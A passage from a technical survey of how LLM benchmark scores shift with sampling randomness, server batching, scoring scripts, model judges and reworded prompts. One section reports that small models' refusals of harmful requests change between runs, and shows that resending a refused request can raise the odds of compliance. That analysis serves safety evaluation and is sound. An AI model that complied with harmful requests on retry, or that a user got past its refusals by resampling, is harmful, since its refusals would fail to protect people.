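| GPT-4o, professional accounting | 74.5 | 57.8 | 89.0 | 66.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 69.0 | 44.0 | 88.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 38.0 | 34.0 | 39.0 | 89.0 | 76.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 31.5 | 3.0 | 75.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The total score varied much less than the individual answers, but the best and worst runs were 5 to 15 points apart on some tasks. Models were less stable when they wrote longer responses, since each extra token is another chance for two runs to diverge. Atil and colleagues warn that their program for extracting answers relied on many hand-written rules, so the exact figures might not be reproducible.

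The models are old, but the cause applies to newer ones. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article by Horace He, traces it to the way servers share their processors among users:

1. Computers store most of these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition matters. With three digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.
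2. A server handles many people's requests together in a batch. The fastest way of dividing up the additions depends on the size of the batch, so their order does too.
3. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can neither see nor control.
4. The same request can therefore get very slightly different scores at different times. If two tokens are almost tied, the leader can change, and everything the model writes afterwards follows from a different text.

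The article rejects the more common explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time. Atil and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B gave identical outputs when they ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, which fits the article's account.

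To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. The repeatable software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 with the faster of two repeatable versions.

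Both continuations about Feynman are true, so much of this variation may be harmless. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that 1% to 7% of outputs differed under greedy decoding when compared letter by letter, but a model judge found more than 99% equivalent in meaning. The variation is more likely to affect results when a model reasons at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that small rounding differences in a reasoning model's early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change its accuracy. A study that tests rewording on a shared server should therefore run the original text more than once, even under greedy decoding.

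### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs of the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. For a single task with success probability $p$, they are $1-(1-p)^k$ and $p^k$. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where a company needs the same request to go well every time. Pass@k suits programming tasks with automatic tests, because a developer can run the model several times and keep a program that passes. Pass@k is less useful when there is no way to recognise the right answer. Random guessing on a four-option question has a pass@10 of 94%, so Mixtral's 75% in the table above is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

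A tester doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate both measures from $n$ runs, of which $c$ succeeded. For each task, Yao and colleagues use

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $n$. They then average over tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in three of five runs and $k$ is 2. The five runs form ten pairs. In three pairs both runs succeed, in one both fail, and in six there is one of each. The estimates are therefore 0.3 for pass^2 and 0.9 for pass@2.

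Squaring the observed success rate, which gives 0.36 here, overestimates pass^2 on average because noise in the rate raises the average of its square. If the true success rate is 0.6, pass^2 is 0.36, but the squares from many five-run tests would average 0.41. Counting pairs avoids this bias because it averages the outcome over every subset of $k$ runs, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains for pass@k. Each subset is a fair sample of what $k$ runs can produce.

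Yao and colleagues tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. GPT-4 played a customer who asked the agent for help with tasks such as returning an order. The agent succeeded if it gave the customer the required information and left the company's database in the right state. GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25%. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the customer at temperature 1, so the customer's messages differed from run to run. Pass^k on this benchmark therefore reflects both the agent's own randomness and some natural rewording of the same request.

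A harder successor uses a simulated bank with 698 documents of product information and rules. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, report a best single-run success rate of 25.5% and a best pass^4 of 13.4%, both for GPT-5.2 but with different search tools. When they gave the agents the necessary documents, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 39.7% in a single run and 26.8% for pass^4. They checked 194 conversations and found four (about 2%) in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could have prevented success. If such mistakes were equally likely on every task, even a perfect agent would have a pass^4 of only about 92%.

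Newer models do better on other benchmarks but still fail intermittently. On the 555 business-software tasks of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded 85.5% of the time on average and completed 78.2% of tasks in all three runs. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 83.3% and 73.5%. The gaps were larger over eight runs of the auditing tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), shown in percent.

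| Model | Single run | All 8 succeed | At least one succeeds | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69 | 44 | 87 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 31 | 82 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 18 | 64 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 13 | 76 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 | 7 | 64 | 57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28 | 18 | 44 | 26 |

The last column, the difference between the two before it, is the share of tasks that a model completed in some runs and failed in others. If GPT-6 Astra had a 44% chance on every task, it would complete about 0.1% of them in all eight runs. It completed 13%, so it must reliably complete some tasks and almost always fail others, with a large group in between. Gemini 3.8 Flash is far behind GPT-6 Astra in a single run but ahead of it when all eight must succeed. GPT-6 Astra is clearly better for someone who can check the work and try again. Gemini is slightly better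 for someone who needs the same task done correctly every time, although neither model is good enough for that.

### Small mathematics tests

The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common test for reasoning models, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points out of 100. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on it with 20 seeds each, at a temperature of 0.8. They also used a 40-question competition and the 500-question MATH-500. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, with the largest on the two smaller tests.

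The upper figure is too high to be a standard deviation. If the model's results on different questions are independent, the standard deviation of the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}},$$

which can't exceed 9.1 points for 30 questions. The 15 points are probably the distance between the best and worst seeds. In a later set of runs with ten seeds per model, Hochlehnert and colleagues found standard deviations on AIME between 0 and 8.9 points, which fits the formula.

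Scores can still vary a lot between runs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger R1 scored 28.7% on AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Two runs of this model would differ by 7 points or more about a third of the time. On MATH-500, the model's standard deviation was 0.3 points.

Several research groups had trained this small model further and reported improvements. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and other tests for its Open-RS series. Over ten seeds, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME for the three Open-RS versions, and found no significant improvement over the original model. DeepScaleR, another further-trained version of the original, scored 37.0%, a real gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small, since averaging over ten would cut a standard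 error of 4.8 points to 1.5.

They also varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, averaging over seeds at each step. A model's average score moved by up to 15 points, a larger change than seed noise would produce. Higher temperatures tended to give higher peak scores and more variation between runs. In other experiments, however, temperature barely changed average scores.

Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest running each model at its own best temperature when comparing models. This is fair to models whose developers tuned them for different settings, but the temperature has to be chosen on questions that aren't used in the comparison. Even if temperature made no difference, a tester who tried 11 temperatures with ten seeds each and kept the best temperature would raise this model's AIME score by about 2 points through luck.

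The same model's average on AIME differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. With ten seeds on each cluster, chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 4 points, so the hardware probably accounts for only part of the difference.

### Refusals that change between runs

Safety tests usually record one response to each harmful request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests had no added text designed to get past a refusal. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once.

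| Model | $T = 0$ | $T = 0.3$ | $T = 0.7$ | $T = 1$ | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |

Larsen's main result, that 18% to 28% of requests change label, comes from the last column, which pools all four temperatures. The other columns are closer to what users of a given system experience. The pooled figures are higher partly because the temperature varied and partly because a label has more chances to change across 20 responses than across five. Sampling 20 responses at a single temperature would separate these two causes.

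Noise in the judge's labels alone produced at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at temperature 0, and Llama's pooled figure rose from 27.3% to 32% when a different model did the labelling. The figures also count changes from refusal to partial help, so they overstate how often a model switched between refusing and fully complying.

The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The models may have had clearer training on self-harm than on copyrighted material. All four models are small, and larger ones may be more stable.

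A model that rarely complies with harmful requests can still pose a safety risk, because a person can attack it by resending a refused request unchanged. If the model complies with a particular request 5% of the time, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 attempts is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Pass@k measures this risk when compliance is counted as success.

### Is temperature really a perturbation?

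A developer can set the temperature but not the wording of users' requests. If an application always runs at 0.2, a poor result at 1 doesn't affect its users, which is a good reason not to report the spread across temperatures as a measure of fragility. Comparing temperatures is still useful to a developer who hasn't chosen a setting, or to a company whose customers choose their own.

The objection doesn't apply to repeated runs at the temperature in use. Once the developer has set the temperature, the model's answers are sampled at random, so two people who send the same request can get different answers.

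The developer can't remove the problem by choosing a temperature of 0 either. If a model has a 45% chance of giving the right answer and a 55% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, greedy decoding gives everyone the wrong one. Lower temperatures also reduced accuracy for some of the reasoning models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested. In Larsen's experiment, the refusal labels were least stable at temperature 1, but the rate of full compliance was also lowest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the responses may have been less coherent rather than safer. Either way, a developer tuning for stability would choose a different temperature from one tuning for low compliance.

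*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, so the researchers ran the whole task three times at the provider's setting. The success rate was close to 96% each time, and the model produced the same number of valid test cases in every run for 33 of the 43 software requirements.

Resampling works for any model that accepts the same request twice. The tester should start a new conversation for each run and, for an agent, restore the files and databases to their original state. The results reflect both the random draw of tokens and the effects of server load, which an outsider can't separate. This doesn't matter when estimating the variation users see, because they experience both.

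Many reasoning models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Changing it, like changing the temperature, compares two configurations, so it can't replace resampling, and each configuration needs its own repeated runs. In Shi and colleagues' bank, for example, GPT-5.2 with command-line search completed 25.5% of tasks at high reasoning effort and 11.6% with none.

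## How much of the measured fragility comes from the scoring?

A robustness test compares scores, and every score depends on a program that marks answers right or wrong. If a new wording changes only the form of a correct answer and the program marks the new form wrong, the model will look fragile when it isn't.

### Two common ways to score an answer

In pattern matching, a script searches the response for text in an expected form and compares what it finds with the answer key. For example, the script might look for "The answer is", followed by a letter and a full stop.

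| Response to the question about Earth's atmosphere | Script | Person |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is B. | Right | Right |
| The answer is (B). | No match | Right |
| Nitrogen, at about 78%. | No match | Right |
| The answer is A. | Wrong | Wrong |

Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, found that the official scoring script for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, didn't recognise answer letters in brackets. Llama-3.2-11B usually wrote its answers that way and scored 44.8%. The same responses scored 74.3% once the script accepted letters with or without brackets.

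Adding patterns helps, but they are easy to get wrong. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists five, which its script tries in order. As printed, the first would extract the letter I from the word "is" in "The answer is B". A language model then rereads every response, so few such errors probably reach the final scores. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a script for mathematics in several languages that treats every full stop as a decimal point, so a German "10.000", which means ten thousand, could become 10.

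Scripts also differ in what they do when nothing matches. Some count the response as wrong, some guess at random, and some pick the option with the most similar spelling. In one of Hasan and Lwowski's examples, a model had to say whether an industrial part was defective and replied "The object is a nail." The script chose "Yes" because its letters overlapped most with the reply, and gave the model a point. On that benchmark, two of five models scored 21 and 22 points higher under the similar-spelling rule than when unmatched responses counted as wrong. The other three always gave a clear answer letter, so the rule made no difference to their scores.

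The second method compares likelihoods, and the model doesn't write an answer at all. The evaluator computes how probable the model considers each option $a_i$ as a continuation of the prompt $q$, and picks the highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \log P(a_i \mid q).$$

An evaluator can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options, either as letters or as full texts. This always produces an answer, but the model might have written a different one. Suppose the required reply format is "I have chosen option [choice]", and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. The model gives nearly all the probability to the word "I", which leaves perhaps 0.02% for A and 0.01% for B. The evaluator records A, even if the model would have written "I have chosen option B".

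A scoring error looks like fragility only if it changes with the perturbation. Let $p_j$ be the share of questions a model answers correctly under template $j$, and $f_j$ the share of those correct answers that the scoring recognises. If the scoring never credits a wrong answer, the measured accuracy is $p_j f_j$. A model that is right 90% of the time under two templates will score 90% on one and 27% on the other if $f_j$ is 1 for the first and 0.3 for the second.

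*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports an extreme case. In one run, the scoring script marked 154 of 400 responses right without a hint and none of 400 with a misleading hint. Every response it marked wrong contained the right answer, followed by a source marker that the prompt had requested. Once the researchers deleted the marker, all 800 responses counted as right. The hint had changed how often the model added the marker, which caused the whole 38.5-point drop.

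### Twelve templates, scored twice

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts arises in this way. They tested seven models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o wrote one set of 12 templates for all three multiple-choice benchmarks and a separate set of 12 for each of three open-answer benchmarks. The multiple-choice templates differ in more than phrasing. Five each prescribe a different reply format, and four number the options instead of lettering them.

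The models used greedy decoding. Hua and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions by likelihood and, separately, with a model judge. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the right answer and the model's response, and marked whether the response matched the right answer.

When answers were scored by likelihood, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judge scored them, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Hua and colleagues also report a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.035, so the 0.17 is probably a misprint for 0.017.

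They also measured whether models kept their ranking from one template to another. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the same order.

| Benchmark | Likelihood, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

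Only the first two columns can be compared fairly, because the last adds three commercial models, and a ranking is more stable when the models' scores are further apart. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the order of the four open models remained quite unstable even with the judge.

For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the conventional rule counts the words an answer shares with the reference, so "Fifty years" gets half credit when the reference is "50 years". Scoring with the judge instead raised the rank correlation to 0.87, from either 0.59 or 0.40 (Hua and colleagues give both figures). SimpleQA has no conventional rule, and its rank correlation was 0.81 when the judge scored the answers.

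MATH is the exception. Its scoring rule takes the final answer from a marked place in the response, simplifies it and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. With either this rule or the judge, the rank correlation was 0.96 and accuracy varied little. Hua and colleagues conclude that a well-designed rule can be as stable as a judge.

The prompts may partly explain this result, because they included worked examples that probably showed the models where to put the final answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models without worked examples and told them to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. Its scoring rule for mathematics also checked for equivalence, but Llama-3 70B got the format wrong more than 60% of the time, and the model's measured accuracy was 30 points too low.

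Hua and colleagues found the same pattern in older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, switching to the judge cut the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. The size of the artefact depends on the comparison, and likelihood scoring probably does especially badly with templates that prescribe different forms of reply. The 0.28 therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how much of the fragility in other studies comes from the scoring.

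### The same answers, marked by people

To check the judge, three students marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers came from Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1-mini for the others.

| Benchmark | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
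| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| MATH | 68% |
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| All six | 73% |

Hua and colleagues read these figures as evidence that templates have minimal effect on correctness. But the figures also mean that 27% of questions switched between right and wrong at least once, and 48% did on GPQA Diamond. On MATH, 32% switched, but average scores and rankings barely moved because the gains and losses largely cancelled, as they do with reworded questions. The 73% that never switched also includes questions the model got wrong every time, which are probably common on a test as hard as SimpleQA.

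Twelve templates give each question many chances to switch, so the effect of replacing one template with another is smaller. It can be estimated from Fleiss' $\kappa$, the agreement measure that Hua and colleagues report, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If $p$ is the overall share of right answers, two randomly chosen templates give different verdicts on a fraction

$$(1-\kappa)\times 2p(1-p)$$

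of the questions. The second factor can't exceed one half. With $\kappa = 0.67$ on GPQA Diamond, two templates therefore disagree on at most about 16% of questions, and with $\kappa = 0.81$ for all six benchmarks, on at most about 9%.

Marking errors could explain some of the switches on NarrativeQA, where the students often disagreed with each other, but not many on GPQA Diamond, where their agreement was 0.91 and the majority decided each mark.

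Hua and colleagues are therefore right about average scores, which hardly depended on the template once the scoring recognised correct answers. Their data don't support the stronger claim that the answers themselves are stable. They also varied only the templates, so their experiment can't show how much of the fragility under reworded questions comes from scoring.

### When the wording of the options decides the score

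Likelihood scoring can go wrong even when the template stays the same. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) shows that this scoring favors options phrased in ways the model has often seen. The table gives the log-likelihoods from a model with 1 billion parameters for a question about ecological relationships. The values are negative, so the option with the value closest to zero is taken as the model's answer.

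| Option | Original phrasing | Best phrasing found |
|---|---|---|
| predator-prey | −5.2 | −5.2 |
| mutualism | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| parasite-host (correct) | −4.2 | −0.5, as "parasitism" |
| commensalism | −4.2 | −4.2 |

The model gives "parasite-host" a probability of about 1.5% and "parasitism" about 61%. With the original phrasing, it loses the point to "mutualism".

Their method, ParaEval, has Claude write five alternatives for every option, right or wrong. Each option then gets the score of its best phrasing,

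$$\hat{s}_i = \max_j \log P(a_i^{(j)} \mid q),$$

where $a_i^{(j)}$ is phrasing $j$ of option $i$, and the option with the highest score wins.

To test it, Janeiro and colleagues trained two English models meant to have the same knowledge but different phrasing, one on a collection of web pages and the other on the same pages after translation into Spanish and back. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, the first model scored 44.5% and the second 40.1% with ordinary scoring, compared with 41.5% and 42.7% with ParaEval. On ARC-Easy, the gap shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1. They repeated the comparison with separate English and Spanish models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the largest gap, 3.8 points on MMLU, fell to 0.5.

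ParaEval can lower scores as well as raise them. For the 1-billion-parameter English model on ARC-Easy, it changed 102 answers from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. In one of those 149 cases, the model had correctly preferred "They slow down" (−9.9) to "They speed up" (−12.5). When the options were reworded, it narrowly preferred the wrong answer, "Their speed increases" (−8.1), to "Their speed decreases" (−8.2). Ordinary scoring had given the model credit for knowledge it probably didn't have.

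Janeiro and colleagues also tried choosing the best phrasing for the correct option alone. This raised the small model's accuracy on MMLU from 33.3% to 62.5%, but the increase is poor evidence of hidden knowledge. Even if all scores were random, the correct option would get the highest score 6/9, or 67%, of the time, because it would have six chances and the three wrong options would have one each. Janeiro and colleagues warn that this version is too optimistic, which is why ParaEval rephrases every option.

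Taking the maximum tests whether a model recognises the answer in *some* phrasing, while averaging over the phrasings tests whether it does so consistently. With averaging, the gap between the English and Spanish models was wider than under ordinary scoring (4.8 points on ARC-Easy, compared with 2.3). ParaEval is therefore useful for comparing knowledge, but using it to measure robustness would remove the variation the tester wants to see.

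In four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, ParaEval reduced the gap between English and Spanish by only 14% to 32%. These models were not trained on matched English and Spanish data, so much of the remaining gap may be a real difference in ability.

### When a rewording breaks the format

Rewording can also make a model stop following the requested format. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, wrote five variants of each of 150 requests and gave them to five small models at temperature 0. For the requests that called for just a label or a single choice, only about 22% of the responses to the variants contained the correct label. Liu and Meng describe the other 78% as drifting away from the permitted answers, often into conversational prose. The two shares add up to 100%, so the 78% seems to also include responses with a wrong label. The result also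 depends on whether each variant repeats the format instruction, since prose is a reasonable reply to a request that no longer rules it out.

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, assessed the answer separately from its format. Eight open models sorted 4,000 news items into four categories and had to return each result as JSON containing the category, a short supporting quotation and three telling phrases. Maiti and Chowdhury wrote the instructions in four ways, with the same requirements, and ran each version three times. The table shows the percentage of responses from which a program could extract valid JSON.

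| Model | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Same category as under the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 96.0 | 83–94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6 | 31.2 | 97.9 | 30.9 | 94–95 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 | 91–93 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.2 | 28.9 | 88.6 | 14.1 | 20–35 |

When the instructions changed, Qwen kept choosing the same categories but no longer reliably produced valid JSON. In one response it correctly chose "Sports" but left out the square brackets around the three phrases, so a program couldn't read the response. Chance doesn't explain these failures, because under the original instructions Qwen produced valid JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of the items. The other four models behaved much like Mistral.

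Whether such a response is a failure depends on how it is used. A person can understand "Sports" without the brackets, but a program that needs them to file news items can't extract a label. For that use, 31% is a more accurate measure of performance than 94%, and the drop isn't a scoring artefact, because the application would reject the same responses as the test.

The scoring program also has to match the application. Under the original instructions, 98.6% of Qwen's responses contained valid JSON, but only 13.6% contained nothing else, and 50.3% met every requirement, including the length of the quotation. Software that searches the response for JSON could read almost all of these responses, but software that expects JSON alone would fail on most of them. A tester should therefore score the format with the application's own software and score the content separately.

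Developers can prevent many format errors by retrying failed requests or by restricting the model to tokens that keep the JSON valid. Neither ensures that the content is right, since valid JSON can still contain a quotation that isn't in the article. Developers also write the instructions and can keep a version that works. They have less control over changes in the content of the request, which Liu and Meng studied.

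### Errors that a model judge adds

A judge has to be capable enough for the task. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared several scoring methods with the verdicts of a larger model, which had matched people's verdicts 97.5% of the time. The table gives each method's agreement with the larger model, in percent.

| Method | MMLU | SQuAD | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching and rules | 88.1 | 72.3 | 73.3 |
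| Qwen-3 0.6B as judge | 50.2 | 62.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen-3 14B as judge | 98.6 | 81.1 | 93.6 |
| BERT-as-a-Judge (0.2B, trained for the task) | 98.5 | 89.3 | 93.7 |

The smallest general-purpose judge did worse than the rules it was meant to replace. BERT-as-a-Judge did as well as a judge about 70 times its size, but it was trained on that judge's verdicts and may have picked up the same mistakes.

Steady scores don't prove that a judge is accurate. A judge that accepted every answer would give every template 100%, with a standard deviation of 0. Hua and colleagues' argument therefore depends on their comparison of the judge with the students. Agreement between the judge and the students, corrected for chance, was 0.98 on ARC-Challenge but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students agreed with each other barely more than with the judge.

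The choice of judge can also change the result. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own ARC-Challenge answers, the standard deviation of its scores across templates was 0.020, four times the figure with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The other six models' figures were nearly the same with either judge. Misjudged answers under one or two of the 12 templates could produce a difference this large.

Occasional judging errors, like occasional faulty rewordings, distort counts of unstable questions more than they distort average scores, so a judge that is accurate enough for comparing averages may be too noisy for counting unstable questions. If a judge gets a random 2% of verdicts wrong, a model's average score moves by at most 2 points, but about 22% of the questions the model answers correctly under all 12 templates will get at least one wrong verdict and so look unstable.

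Judges are also sensitive to wording and to the order of the responses they compare. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges the same pairs of responses with two equivalent wordings of the instructions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both wordings for eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for seven. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking one against a reference. Still, a tester who rewords the questions should keep the judge's instructions fixed.

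*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) combines the methods. For multiple-choice questions, a script checks each response against six patterns, and a judge reads only the responses that match none of them. For short answers, three judges from different companies vote. The benchmark records which method produced each verdict, so a tester can see whether a new wording sent more responses to the judge, which would mean their format had changed. The score excludes responses that neither the script nor the judge can interpret. This is risky in a robustness test, because if one wording produces more of these responses than another, the two scores no longer cover the same questions.

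## How should the results be combined, and how many variations are enough?

A tester who asks every question in several wordings gets a grid of right and wrong answers. The average over the grid estimates how likely the model is to answer a random question correctly in a random wording, but it doesn't show how the right answers are distributed across questions and wordings.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A solves the same 60 questions in any wording and never solves the other 40. Model B has a 60% chance of solving each question, independently for each wording.

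| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Questions solved in at least one of five wordings | 60% | 99% |
| Questions solved in all five wordings | 60% | 8% |

Model B is better for someone who can recognise a right answer and is willing to rephrase the question until they get one, while a company that needs the same question answered correctly for five customers in a row is better off with Model A.

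### Accessibility profiles

In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih and colleagues build a general method from this contrast. They define the accessibility of a question, $A_q$, as the probability that a model answers it correctly in a randomly drawn wording, with the template, option order and decoding settings fixed. The accessibility profile is the set of these probabilities for a whole benchmark. Two measures follow from it:

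$$\text{Access@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\left[1-(1-A_q)^k\right], \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\left[A_q^k\right].$$

Access@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ wordings succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. They correspond to pass@k and pass^k, with $k$ wordings in place of $k$ runs. For model B, Access@5 is $1 - 0.4^5$ and Reliable@5 is $0.6^5$.

Testers can estimate Reliable@$k$ and Access@$k$ as they do for repeated runs, by averaging over every possible choice of $k$ of the tested wordings. Suppose a model succeeds on six of eight wordings and $k = 5$. It succeeds on all five wordings in six of the 56 possible choices, so the estimate of Reliable@5 is 11%. Every choice includes at least one success, so the estimate of Access@5 is 100%. This method needs at least $k$ wordings per question.

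The reliability curve plots $R(\tau)$, the share of questions with an accessibility of at least $\tau$, for each level $\tau$ between 0 and 1. Model A's curve is flat at 60%. Model B's curve stays at 100% up to $\tau = 0.6$ and then drops to zero. The area under each curve equals the model's average accuracy, which is 0.6 for both.

Faghih and colleagues prove a result about models with equal averages whose curves cross exactly once. The model whose curve is higher to the right of the crossing does at least as well on Reliable@k for every $k$, and no better on Access@k. The reason is easiest to see when both measures are written as weighted areas under the curve:

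$$\text{Reliable@}k = \int_0^1 k\tau^{k-1}R(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad \text{Access@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}R(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Because the averages are equal, model A's curve gains as much area to the right of the crossing as it loses to the left. Reliable@k gives more weight to higher values of $\tau$, so the gain counts for more than the loss, while Access@k gives more weight to lower values, so the loss counts for more.

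They tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks, including BFCL, which checks whether a model calls software tools correctly. Each question typically had 7 to 10 wordings. In their earlier study, GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and checked the rewordings. This time it wrote them, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini checked them. The table gives the median across models, in percent.

| Benchmark | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one | Result depends on the wording |
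|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2.9 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.3 | 18.5 | 76.6 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | 93.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 | 19.7 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 93.4 | 23.6 |
| MMLU | 70.6 | 46.1 | 87.2 | 37.0 |
| BFCL | 74.2 | 58.2 | 84.1 | 23.5 |

The figures in the last column would grow if the testers added wordings, and they include the effects of any faulty rewordings that got past the checks. They are therefore a poor basis for comparing benchmarks. Comparing models on one benchmark is safer, because all the models received the same texts.

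Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the models in opposite orders for 62 (53%) of the 118 pairs whose average accessibilities were within 2 points of each other. This is partly expected when averages are so close. Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average, so if two models have the same average, the one that leads on one measure trails by the same amount on the other. Near-ties at $k = 5$ behave similarly. Most of the reversals were also small. Both gaps exceeded 2 points for only 11 of the 118 pairs, and both were statistically significant for eight.

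Those few were large enough to affect a choice between models. On MMLU, the averages for Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B were within 0.1 points, but Llama-3 was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 behind on Access@5. On BFCL, GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead of the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B on Reliable@5 and 6.8 behind on Access@5. A question with accessibility $A_q$ takes an average of $1/A_q$ attempts to solve, if each attempt uses a new wording and someone can tell when the answer is right. Faghih and colleagues calculate that, on the questions each model can solve at all, Qwen would need an average of 1.92 attempts and GPT-5.4-Mini 1.50.

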